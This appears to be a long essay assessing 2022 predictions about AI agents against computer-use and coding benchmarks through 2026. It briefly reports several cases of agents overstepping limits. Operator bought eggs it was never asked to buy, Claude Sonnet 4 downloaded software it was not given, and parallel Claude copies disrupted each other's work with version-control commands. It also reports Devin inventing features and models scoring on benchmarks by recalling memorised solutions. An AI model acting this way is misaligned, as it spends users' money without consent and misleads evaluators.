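Adept was right that a trained model could operate ordinary software through the interface people use, as other companies' computer-use products later confirmed. It was probably wrong about ACT-1's custom rendering, which it later abandoned. There is a better case that Adept was wrong about its business. In 2024, Luan expected general models to become commodities and thought that a company devoted to agents would keep an advantage. But the developers of general models went on to train their own models to use tools and screens.

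Adept was early. It had to build its own models that could read a screen because nobody sold a good enough one, and OpenAI and Google later released theirs. The evidence published by 2022 also gave Adept little reason to invest in training by trial and error, which greatly improved agents only once language models were stronger.

Luan's own explanation was a lack of money. He told Heath he saw four research problems left to solve, each needing a computing cluster costing tens of billions of dollars. Even $10 billion is about 24 times what Adept raised in its two rounds. He could have kept the company going by selling small models or building agents on top of someone else's models, but he said neither appealed to him. So Adept was short of money for the research its founder wanted to do, which isn't quite the same as being unable to make a useful agent.

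Joining Amazon should have removed that limit, and in August 2025 Luan thought agents were less than a year from a breakthrough comparable to GPT. In July 2026 Amazon closed the San Francisco site. The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab* described the closure as a retreat from a race Amazon had never led, although GeekWire reported that the company's research on frontier models would continue under Pieter Abbeel, a roboticist at Berkeley, and that Nova Act was still on sale. The laboratory had about 80 people at its peak, and it isn't publicly known how much of Amazon's computing power they could use. The closure makes it harder to believe that Adept lacked only a richer parent company, though it doesn't refute Luan's explanation.

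## Agents that operate a computer screen, 2024 and 2025

In October 2024, four months after Amazon hired most of Adept's founders, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could look at a screen, move the cursor, click and type. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, which carried out tasks in a web browser, and in July it combined Operator with deep research in ChatGPT agent. These are computer-use agents, which work through the same graphical interface a person uses. They came close to what Adept had described in 2022, so their record is the best test of Adept's four claims.

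### From a screenshot to a click

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, set out the loop that such an agent follows:

1. The scaffold takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's request and the last few steps.
2. The model writes an action, such as a right-click at a point 300 pixels across and 540 down, a keyboard shortcut, or some text to type.
3. The scaffold carries out the action and takes a new screenshot.
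4. The loop continues until the model declares the task finished or impossible, or runs out of steps.

To rename a spreadsheet tab "March", for example, the model double-clicks where it estimates the tab to be, types the new name and presses Enter. If the click is off by 20 pixels, the model may overwrite a sales figure with "March", and it can detect the mistake only by checking the next screenshot carefully.

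ACT-1 avoided some of this danger by choosing from a list of the page's buttons and text boxes. Xie and colleagues tested two similar aids. The first was the accessibility tree, a text description of windows and controls that operating systems provide for software such as screen readers. The second was a numbered box drawn around each control, so the model could choose a number instead of a point. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could read images, completed 5.3% of tasks from screenshots alone, 12.2% with the tree added and 11.8% with the boxes.

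As late as 2024, an aid similar to Adept's custom rendering more than doubled a model's success rate. Xie and colleagues still expected screenshots alone to work best in the long run. Some programs have no usable accessibility tree, and the tree for a busy screen can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Boxes drawn around screen elements work badly on a spreadsheet with hundreds of cells, or when the agent has to drag something to an exact spot. The prediction proved right fairly soon, as the leading models of late 2025 did far better from screenshots alone than any model of early 2024 had done with such aids.

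An agent can also skip the screen and call a program directly. A few lines of code can fill a thousand spreadsheet cells with no risk of a misplaced click. But this works only where the program or its files allow it, which was Luan's reason for building agents that use screens. ChatGPT agent could do both, with a visual browser for clicking and a terminal for running commands. Most later agents mix the two in some way, so a high score on a "computer use" test doesn't necessarily come from clicking.

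### How OSWorld tests an agent

OSWorld, the best-known test of these agents, has 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a Linux-based operating system. Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours preparing them, drawing on forums, tutorials and their own experience. The tasks involve web browsing, email, documents, spreadsheets, image editing and programming, and 101 of them need more than one program. Each task runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the testers can reset afterwards. The agent often starts in the middle of someone's work, with files already open.

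A script checks the result. If the task was to delete Amazon's cookies, for instance, the script reads the browser's stored cookies to see whether they are gone. Only the final state counts, so an agent that reaches it gets full credit even if it used an unusual method.

For comparison, Xie and colleagues gave the tasks to computer science students who hadn't seen them or used the software before. The students completed 72.4%, with a median time of 112 seconds, and scored between 70% and 75% in every category. These results are a baseline for competent newcomers, and someone who uses the image editor GIMP every day would presumably do better. GPT-4 had the best overall score of any model, 12.2%. It completed 27% of programming and image editing tasks but only 3% of tasks that needed several programs. The models often clicked in the wrong place, repeated themselves, or couldn't handle unexpected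 windows.

Thirty of the tasks are impossible, usually because the user wants a feature that the program lacks, and the right response is to say so. An agent that declared every task impossible would therefore have scored about 8%. In the original tests, in April 2024, the best model working from screenshots alone scored 5.8%.

### The scores from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic reported that its October 2024 model, working from screenshots, scored 14.9% on OSWorld, and 22.0% when allowed more steps. LLM Stats' *OSWorld Extended* lists the higher figure. In January 2025, OpenAI reported 38.1% for the model behind Operator.

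The OSWorld team revised most of the tasks and checking scripts in July 2025 and named the new version OSWorld-Verified. The team also began running agents itself. Its official results, reproduced in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), include a score of 31.3% from a retest of OpenAI's model. The table shows the main steps.

| Date | System | Tasks completed | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
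| April 2024 | GPT-4, reading the accessibility tree | 12.2% | Original tasks, 15 steps |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.0% | Original tasks, extra steps |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's model behind Operator | 38.1% | Original tasks |
| July 2025 | Developers' version of the same model | 31.3% | Revised tasks, 50 steps |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | Revised tasks, 100 steps |
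| December 2025 | UiPath's agent, using Claude Opus 4.5 | 67.1% | Revised tasks, 100 steps |
| December 2025 | Agent S3, using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | 72.6% | Revised tasks, best of ten attempts |
| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | Revised tasks, could also run code |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | Revised tasks, 100 steps |

Agent S3's score in December 2025 was a fraction above the students' 72.4%, but this doesn't show that agents had caught up with people. The students did the tasks before the revision, and Agent S3 made ten attempts at each task and picked one to submit. With one attempt it scored 66.0%, so a fair figure for the end of 2025 is about two-thirds. An agent can make ten attempts at formatting a document on a simulated computer, but not at buying a train ticket for a user.

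Small score differences between systems mean little. Most entries come from a single run, and testers usually leave out eight tasks that need Google Drive, which leaves 361. If we treat those tasks as a random sample, a score near 70% has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 361), or about 2.4 percentage points.

The official results also show how much agents gained from extra steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of tasks within 15 steps, 58.1% within 50 and 62.9% within 100. A person can do most of the tasks in fewer than ten steps, so the agent probably spent many of its steps on detours and on fixing mistakes, but it often finished the task. OpenAI's model from the start of the year gained five points when the limit rose from 15 steps to 50, and nothing more at 100. AutoGPT's users had watched it loop all night, but by late 2025 at least one model could get better results from a longer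 run.

The 2026 figures come from more than one tester. In June, R&D World (2026) reported that Anthropic's own result for Claude Fable 5 was 85.0%, one point below the official result.

### What the tasks measure

The research group Epoch AI went through every task in the revised benchmark and found most of them realistic but simple. The median task needs six actions. One six-action task asks the agent to fill an image's background with green without changing the object in front. Only about 5% of tasks need more than 50 actions, and one of these asks the agent to mark a set of multiple-choice English exams and enter the scores in a spreadsheet.

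Much of the test requires little clicking. About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, where the user types commands, and in another 30% a script can replace much of the work on screen. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 download software for editing spreadsheets even when its scaffold gave it no tool for running code.

The scores could therefore reflect agents that got better at programming and hardly better at using a screen. Assuming that Claude Fable 5 got all of that 45% right without using the mouse, along with every impossible task (another 8%), gives a rough minimum for its skill with a screen. Its score of 86% would still include 33 of the remaining 47 percentage points, or about 70% of the tasks that need a screen. The same calculation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives 21%. The true figures are probably a good deal higher than these minimums, but the evidence for skill with a screen was much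 weaker at the end of 2025 than the headline score suggests.

About a tenth of OSWorld's tasks have serious errors. In one, the user asks the agent to zoom out a little because a spreadsheet's cells are too big to click on. The scoring script checks only that the zoom has decreased, so an agent passes even if it makes the page too small to read. Other scripts reject correct work. A score around 90% may therefore be close to the highest the test can measure. The OSWorld team also kept changing task instructions after July 2025, so some of the apparent progress may come from easier or clearer tasks.

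Epoch AI also found that understanding the request was often the hardest part. One task asks the agent to align the first text box on a slide to the right. This could mean moving the box or the words inside it, and the two reviewers disagreed about whether the wording was clear enough. People who knew the usual conventions for slides, images or code were less likely to find such instructions hopelessly ambiguous. The Algorithmic Bridge had raised the concern in 2022 that a written request wouldn't convey enough context, and the problem appears even in tasks that take two minutes.

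### From test scores to useful work

Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) called the leading agents of mid-2025 "practically unusable" in *OSWorld-Human* because they could take tens of minutes to do something a person does in a few. Most of that time went on calls to large models for planning and reflection, which helped agents notice their mistakes but also made them slow.

Slowness matters less if the user can walk away, but in 2025 that was risky. In *I let ChatGPT's new "agent" manage my life*, Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post (2025) describes asking Operator to find the cheapest eggs he could have delivered. Operator ordered a dozen for $31.43, including delivery, without asking him first. Its ability to complete a purchase on a website was impressive, but Fowler hadn't asked it to buy anything. One case doesn't show how often this happened, but it does show why a user would want to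 keep watching.

A little arithmetic shows when delegating is worthwhile. Let t be the time a task would take the user, p the chance that the agent succeeds, and c the time the user spends explaining the task and checking the result. If the agent fails, the user does the whole task by hand. Delegating then saves time on average only if

p × t > c.

An agent that succeeds two-thirds of the time on a two-minute task saves the user an average of 80 seconds, minus the time spent writing the request and checking the work, which is barely worth the trouble. This calculation also assumes that the user catches every failure and that failures do no damage, which was not true of Fowler's egg order. Longer tasks offer a much bigger saving if the agent can do them.

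In 2025, agents mostly couldn't complete freelance projects to a standard that a reasonable client would accept. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, gave agents 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including product design, architecture, video animation, data analysis and game development. The freelancers had taken a median of 11.5 hours, at a median price of $200. Each agent received the same brief and files as the freelancer, and people judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

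The best agent, Manus, met that standard on 2.5% of the projects, or about six of them. ChatGPT agent managed 1.3%. Much of the rejected work was incomplete, of poor quality or in damaged files. With p at 2.5% and t at 11.5 hours, using the agent would save time only if the user could brief it and check its work in less than about 17 minutes per project, though each project would take a professional more than a working day. The user would still have to do nearly all of the projects.

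The study is weighted towards design and multimedia work, which is harder for a language model than tasks like sorting invoices, and it gives no credit for a useful first draft. It therefore doesn't show that agents could do only 2.5% of office work, but it does make it hard to believe that anyone could hand over whole projects at the end of 2025. Agents nearly always failed at jobs that would have saved someone a day, though they were fairly good at jobs too short to be worth delegating.

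### Adept's four claims at the end of 2025

The claim that most interaction with computers would be in natural language was wrong by a wide margin. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Gallup (2026) reported that 16% of US employees used AI at work every day in the third quarter of 2026, and that 53% used it at least a few times a year. The figures at the end of 2025 were no higher unless use fell during 2026, which seems very unlikely. They also include every sort of AI, even chatbots that don't operate other programs, and someone who uses a chatbot daily may still click and type for the rest of the day. The survey covers only work in the US, but no plausible correction would turn 16% into most interaction with computers.

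Computer-use agents may have prolonged the use of graphical interfaces. An old program with no API is hard to automate, but if an agent can click through its menus, its owner has less reason to replace it.

Adept's prediction that beginners would become power users without training fared a little better. By late 2025 a person who had never opened GIMP could ask an agent for a green background and would probably get one. But agents got about a third of even simple tasks wrong, which is too many for a beginner who can't check the work. Describing the result precisely also takes some of the expertise a beginner was not supposed to need, as the slides show. Adept partly anticipated this, since it expected ACT-1 to become more helpful by asking for clarifications. The prediction as written was false at the end of 2025, though it came closest to being true in programming.

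The claim about manuals and FAQs is the hardest of the four to check, since a company can rarely tell who reads its manual or why. People did begin to ask chatbots questions that they would once have posted on a forum. But OSWorld's tasks come partly from forums and tutorials, and a user whose agent failed at one of them still needed instructions that a person could follow. The prediction that manuals and FAQs would be "for models, not for people" was therefore wrong, though it would have been a good one if it had said they would be for both.

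Adept's remaining claim was that AI teammates would speed up breakthroughs in all fields. Only the word "all" makes the claim testable, and on that reading it failed. Models won medals in mathematics and programming contests, but in 2025 there was little sign of faster breakthroughs across most of science and engineering. An agent that failed at a third of two-minute tasks could not have done much for drug design by operating a chemist's software. Where AI did help researchers, it mostly helped by writing, coding and reasoning, whereas Adept had expected the help to come from "action transformers".

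At the end of 2025, computer-use agents still had an easily noticeable delay. Adept had predicted that the delay would become imperceptible but gave no date, so the prediction can't be judged wrong yet.

Adept may have misjudged the technology less badly than it misjudged the date. All four claims depended on agents being reliable enough to work unsupervised, and on people then changing how they work. By December 2025 agents had improved greatly at short tasks, but they weren't yet that reliable, and most work habits hadn't had time to change.

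### Longer tasks in 2026

As agents' scores on the original benchmark approached its ceiling, the OSWorld team built a harder one. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI, compared with under two minutes for the first version. Each task has many checkpoints, and an agent's score can differ greatly depending on whether it gets partial credit for the checkpoints it passes or must pass all of them to succeed.

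OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the company's September 2026 model, reports a partial score of 72.6% on the tasks that work without an internet connection, up from 65.7% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing these scores with the 86% on the original benchmark requires care, because an agent can pass most checkpoints and still leave nearly every task unfinished. On similar long computer tasks earlier in 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% in partial credit but completed only 20.6% of the tasks in full. Even 20.6% is a large change from 2025. At that rate, delegating a 1.6-hour task saves time on average if explaining it and checking the result take less than about 20 minutes, and work that is mostly right may need only a little repair.

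The complaint about speed is also much weaker now. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75. Both are faster than the median time for a skilled person, though OpenAI timed its models on only part of the benchmark. A user would notice a 40-minute wait, but it's reasonable if they can do something else in the meantime.

OpenAI has also worked on unclear requests, and reports that GPT-6 Astra fills in routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome, much as Adept had hoped ACT-1 would. The model scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work with many steps. Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that the model's successor scored 5.2 points higher in November, at less than a third of the cost.

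Events in 2026 have added the most support to the claim about breakthroughs, at least in mathematics. For more than ten years, the best result on gaps between prime numbers was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered this to 240, and GPT-6 Astra then helped to lower it to 186. This is the kind of help Adept promised from an AI teammate, although proving a theorem about primes doesn't require operating a computer screen.

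OpenAI also revived Adept's boldest idea when it presented GPT-6 Astra as the start of an era in which people need never click or type again if they don't want to, according to *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026). The model is far more capable than ACT-1 was, and OpenAI published scores, whereas Adept had published only videos. But in the quarter GPT-6 Astra launched, Gallup found that nearly half of US employees were using AI at work less than a few times a year, if at all.

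## Agents that write and repair software

The first agents that large numbers of people used for real work wrote software. None of the three 2022 demonstrations involved programming. SayCan fetched sponges, ReAct looked up facts on Wikipedia, and ACT-1 worked in sales software. By February 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was writing about 4% of the commits (saved changes) on GitHub, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. Agents caught on first in programming largely because of how programmers already worked.

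### What people expected of code in 2022

In 2022 most programmers who used AI used it to complete code. Codex, an OpenAI language model trained on public code, could fill in a short function from its name and a description. GitHub's Copilot used Codex to suggest the next lines as a programmer typed. AlphaCode, which DeepMind announced that February, wrote whole programs for programming contests. It ranked on average within the top 54.3% of more than 5,000 human contestants, according to *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* (2022). For each problem, AlphaCode generated a huge number of programs and discarded those that failed the problem's example tests, without trying to repair any.

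In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) expected code-generation systems to make existing programmers more productive, for example through longer completions. They gave no dates, but thought that further in the future programmers might leave the details to a model, much as most no longer write in assembly language. "More extreme systems" might let people create software without knowing how to code.

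Outsiders argued mainly about jobs. Fortune (2022) thought Copilot threatened coders no more than autocomplete in Word threatens novelists, but called it a sign of things to come. In *Fallacies of AI Driven Coding*, the sceptical programmer yegor256 (2022) complained that the press had already announced that AI would replace programmers. Shore, in *AlphaCode and the Future of Programming*, considered algorithms and mathematics a very small part of the job, and its core to be working out what people want and expressing it in a way that is easy to change later.

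Marcus made the most precise forecast, in a bet that June. He predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or from talking to a non-expert. The terms excluded gluing together existing libraries (The Next Web, 2022). Vivek Wadhwa, a technology entrepreneur, matched Marcus's stake (Marcus and Wadhwa, 2022).

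Matt Welsh, a former computer science professor at Harvard, took the opposite view. In Communications of the ACM in January 2023, he wrote that AIs would ultimately write all programs, leaving humans "at best, a supervisory role". The next month, The New Stack's *Coding Sucks Anyway* (2023) summarised his view as a prediction that programming would end "within 3 years".

Some people expected autonomous coding, and the model in Cotra's 2022 scenario wrote code. But these forecasts mostly went straight from autocomplete to a world with little need for programmers. None described the kind of agent that arrived first, which takes a bug report, works on it alone for a while and gives a programmer a proposed fix to review.

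### One bug report from start to finish

Django is a popular toolkit for building websites in Python. One real bug report pointed out that its login function, `authenticate()`, queried the database even when it had no username to look up. An agent might deal with the report like this:

1. The model asks the scaffold to search the project for the function, and finds it in a file called `backends.py`.
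2. It reads the code. If the username is missing, the function first looks for it under another name, because some websites have people log in with an email address. Then it queries the database.
3. The model adds a check at the top of the function that stops if the username or password is missing.
4. The scaffold runs the project's tests. The reported bug is gone, but a test that logs in with an email address now fails.
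5. The scaffold adds the error message to the model's context. The model works out that its check rejects email logins before the function has looked for the address, and moves the check down a few lines.
6. The tests pass, and the agent submits a pull request, which is a proposed change for the project's maintainers to review.

This run is invented, but the bug, the correct fix and the misplaced check are real. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes asking GPT-5.2 to recall the fix. The company says the model produced the exact fix, but the output wrongly places the right check above the search for the other name. A person reading it quickly might well approve it, but a test that logs in by email would fail.

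### Why code came first

In this example, the agent worked almost entirely by reading and writing text, and it didn't have to click on anything. Language models had also already learned from a great deal of public code. *SWE-agent*, a Princeton project from May 2024, gave the model an interface designed for agents. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) credits it with showing that such an interface makes agents significantly better at finding their way around a project, editing code and running tests. Adept had bet on agents using the same screens as people, but coding agents did well partly by avoiding them.

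Mistakes also do little lasting harm. Programmers' version-control software keeps earlier states of a project, so an agent can undo a bad edit in a second, whereas SayCan's robot couldn't undo dropping a can. If an agent has a 20% chance of fixing a bug and makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

Extra attempts help only if the agent can tell which one worked. Tests make that possible, but they can also pass wrong fixes. Suppose the tests accept every correct fix and one in ten wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts at a 20% success rate, 20 correct fixes and 8 wrong ones pass, so 29% of the fixes that pass are wrong. Li and colleagues found in 2022 that incorrect programs commonly passed the tests in earlier benchmarks.

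The same tests can supply the reward in reinforcement learning, and open-source projects contain a huge number of old bugs to practise on. Luan's group at Amazon had to build simulated programs to get something similar for office software. Rewards of this kind probably account for a good deal of the leading laboratories' progress, but the laboratories publish too little about their training to show how much.

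Programmers were also unusually well-suited customers because they could read what the agent had written and already reviewed each other's changes before accepting them. An agent that was right half the time could fit into that routine, whereas a household robot with the same error rate would be dangerous.

### SWE-bench from 2023 to 2025

*SWE-bench* (2023) turned this kind of work into a benchmark. Its 2,294 problems come from GitHub issues, mostly bug reports and feature requests, in 12 popular Python projects. The model receives the issue and the code as it stood before a person resolved it. The model's change must then pass all of a set of hidden tests, which check that it resolves the issue and breaks nothing else. The best model in the original paper, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems.

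In March 2024, the start-up Cognition launched Devin as a fully autonomous software engineer. The company claimed that Devin scored 13.86%, roughly three times the score of earlier systems.

Some of SWE-bench's hidden tests rejected correct fixes, and some issues were too vague to have one right answer. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers checking each one. In August 2024, it released SWE-bench Verified, which contains the 500 problems that passed the review. Scores on the two sets aren't comparable, because the review removed many unfair problems.

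| Date | System | Original SWE-bench | SWE-bench Verified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | Claude 2 | 1.96% | – |
| March 2024 | Devin | 13.86% | – |
| Early 2025 | Leading models | – | 40–52% |
| About August 2025 | Best model | – | 74.9% |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 80.9% |

The problems changed between the second and third rows, which explains part of the jump. The rise within the last column has other explanations.

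### Why OpenAI abandoned its own benchmark

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on Verified and advised other developers to do the same. Its staff had examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems.

Many of the tests were too narrow. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that didn't appear in the issue, so a fix that used any other name failed. Other tests were too broad. One issue described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked whether two other faults had been fixed.

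About 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, are faulty. A model that had only the issue and the code to work from would therefore struggle to score much above 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%.

Some models did have information that wasn't in the problems they were given. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added about six percentage points to its score. In one, its chain of thought contained a detail from Django's release notes that wasn't in the issue. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory. OpenAI had a possible motive for criticising a benchmark that a competitor was leading, but the evidence against its own model makes the criticism more credible.

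OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer signs of memorised answers. Clauday's *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified* gives Claude Opus 4.5's score on Pro as 45.9% and concludes that half of the model's apparent skill on Verified came from leakage. This doesn't follow, because the two benchmarks contain different problems and Pro's may be harder.

Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* (June 2026) presented a different kind of replacement, which tests whether a project's maintainers would accept a change. Acceptance depends on the change's style, scope and tests as well as on whether it works. *FrontierCode 2.0* made the tasks larger in October 2026. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. A change that fails an essential requirement scores zero. A typical requirement is that an agent told about a bug in one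 place also fixes the same bug in a similar place nearby.

At the launch, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. These scores are weighted, so they aren't the percentage of tasks each model finished. Cognition sells a coding agent and has an interest in what counts as good code, but its benchmark comes closer than Verified to measuring what an employer would want to know.

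### What happened when people used the agents

Husain, Flath and Whitaker (*Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, 2025) gave the agent Devin 20 tasks at their company, Answer.AI, and counted 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 inconclusive results. Devin copied data from a Notion database into a Google spreadsheet in about an hour, with only a few minutes of human help. When they asked it to do something that a hosting service doesn't support, it spent more than a day trying and invented features that didn't exist. One member of the team spent several hours on Devin's attempts at a feature before writing it by hand in 90 minutes.

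The 15% success rate was close to the 13.86% Cognition had advertised, although the tasks were different. The team thought the low success rate was less of a problem than being unable to predict which tasks Devin would complete. Whitaker thought the tasks Devin could do were small enough to do faster by hand, and that it would probably fail at the larger tasks where it might save time.

Later in 2025, researchers at METR ran a randomised trial with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The developers listed 246 tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, an AI code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

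The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed that it had cut it by 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. The trial was small, and the confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, but the gap between the developers' estimates and the measured times is hard to dismiss.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. Those ten took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even when paid. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. The real gain was therefore probably larger,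 by an unknown amount.

Developers' own estimates are much higher. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, and estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. This mismatch is a reason to discount the larger figures, although value isn't the same as speed and the respondents were different people. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

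The evidence of adoption is firmer. During 2025, METR saw more open-source developers using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which shares its name with the 2021 model. Contrary Research reports that 84% of developers used or planned to use AI in 2025, though that figure includes autocomplete. Claude Code's 4% share of GitHub commits is a better measure of agent use, although a commit can be anything from a corrected typo to a new program. There is no comparable figure for Codex.

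### How scores could rise while developers slowed down

The first trial measured how long experts took to work in code they knew well, while SWE-bench measured how often a model working alone could pass hidden tests. METR (2026) tried to measure the difference between passing the tests and being useful. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written pull requests that passed the tests. METR adjusted that figure to account for the maintainers also rejecting about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had once accepted.

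Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other code or didn't solve the problem. METR points out that the models had only one attempt and, unlike human contributors, couldn't respond to criticism. The result therefore doesn't show that the models were incapable of acceptable work, but getting it would have taken someone's time.

As with computer-use agents, delegating a software task saves time only if p × t > c, where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time an expert would need to do the task, and c is the time spent explaining it and checking the result. For a bug that an expert could fix in an hour, t is 60 minutes. In early 2025, models passed the tests on 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified problems. If maintainers would accept half of those fixes, p was about a quarter, and the agent would save an average of 15 minutes before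 subtracting c. If c was 26 minutes, the developer would lose 11 minutes, or about 18% of the hour, which is close to the 19% slowdown.

Nobody measured those 26 minutes, and developers in the trial mostly worked alongside the AI instead of handing over whole bugs. But the calculation shows how a good benchmark score and a slowdown can coexist. If the score rises to 80% and the discount stays the same, the agent saves 24 minutes and the developer almost breaks even. The result also depends on expertise. Someone with five years on a project may know which file to open before they finish reading the bug report, so t, the time by hand, is small. They will also notice faults in the agent's work that a newcomer would miss.

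### The Bun rewrite of 2026

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a far larger job, translating Bun, a program for running and packaging JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to another, Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig code, and memory errors kept causing leaks and crashes. Rust catches many such errors before a program runs, but Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, estimated that translating the code by hand would take three engineers about a year. In May 2026, Claude did it in 11 days under Sumner's supervision, for about $165,000 at list prices.

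Sumner first spent three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files. Then as many as 64 copies of the model worked at once. One copy wrote each piece, and at least two others, which saw only the finished change, looked for faults. Within minutes of the full run starting, copies were disrupting each other's work with version-control commands, so Sumner had Claude rewrite the instructions to forbid those commands. When something went wrong, Sumner generally fixed the process and left the code to Claude.

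Bun's existing tests made this possible. They were written in a third language, so they worked equally well on the old and new versions. The suite had 60,624 tests on Linux, containing nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new version only when it passed the whole suite on every platform.

Even so, 19 known faults got through, all of which the team later fixed. One came from a line that looks almost the same in Zig and Rust. Zig runs the line in every version of the program, but the Rust compiler removes it from the version that users receive. That also removed a step needed to update web pages during development. The fault did not appear in the version that developers used for debugging.

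Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used a model that Anthropic hadn't yet released, so this isn't an independent trial. But outsiders can check Sumner's claim that Claude Code was already running on the new version. Willison (2026) searched the copy of Claude Code on his own computer and found a Bun version number newer than any official release.

The Bun rewrite doesn't settle Marcus's bet. Marcus asked for reliable code from a description by someone who might not be able to program, whereas Claude had a complete working program to copy, a huge set of tests and an expert in charge, and the result still had bugs. But the rewrite was more than 50 times the length he specified, and it shows that by 2026 length alone was no longer much of an obstacle if an agent could check its work. In Anthropic's customer story *Working at the frontier* (2026), Cognition's head of research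 called Claude Fable 5 the first Claude model he would trust to run overnight. The story is advertising, but the Bun rewrite makes his claim easier to believe.

### How much was foreseeable

By the end of 2022, published papers had described all the main parts of a coding agent. Codex could write code, AlphaCode used tests to choose between attempts, and ReAct put a model in a loop where it could respond to the results of its actions. ReAct also suggested adding reinforcement learning. Someone who combined these ideas could have predicted the form of 2025's coding agents quite accurately, and guessed that agents would handle programming before housework.

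The pace was much harder to predict. A year after ReAct, the best model still solved fewer than one in 50 of SWE-bench's problems, so a forecast that most developers would want to keep using agents by 2026 would have seemed very optimistic. Welsh predicted the direction well, but programming hadn't ended by February 2026, when METR was still studying programmers but struggling to find ones willing to work without AI.

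Shore's view of what makes programming difficult has held up better than most forecasts about jobs. In October 2026, Cognition wrote that models still struggled to work out what users intend, respect unstated constraints and anticipate the long-term effects of a change.

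## The objection that language models cannot plan

Anticipating the effects of a change is a form of planning, which means choosing a sequence of actions in advance because of where it will lead. The most serious objection to language-model agents in 2022 was that language models couldn't do this at all. Put as strongly as possible, the argument goes like this:

1. An agent has to plan in order to do a job with many steps.
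2. The language models of 2022 planned badly, even in toy problems that most people can solve.
3. They planned badly because they had learned to predict likely text, and a plan that looks likely often doesn't work. Larger models would write more convincing plans, but not sounder ones.
4. Useful agents therefore need a different architecture.

The objection combines three claims that need separate evidence: that the models of the time planned badly, that a model trained to predict text cannot in principle plan, and that useful agents need another architecture.

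Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan* (2022) that existing models planned badly. They found this unsurprising, since a language model just supplies the most likely continuation of a text, but they explicitly didn't claim that no such system could ever do better. The group took a bolder position in February 2024, when Kambhampati, Valmeekam and others published *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*.

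LeCun made the claim about architecture. In his June 2022 paper, he wanted machines that "learn more like animals and humans, that can reason and plan", driven by their own objectives rather than external rewards. The abstract, which Benzon reposted in *Yann LeCun A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes a predictive world model, which estimates what will follow from an action at several levels of detail. For example, it might predict that a pushed glass will fall and break without predicting where each splinter will land.

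The argument's first step is weaker than it looks, because an agent that can see the result of each action and try again needs less foresight, as the coding agents showed. In 2024, Kambhampati's group complained that reacting is often mistaken for planning in tests set in simulated households and kitchens. That is a good reason not to treat success in those tests as evidence of planning, but it also means an agent could be useful without planning well.

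### A three-block problem

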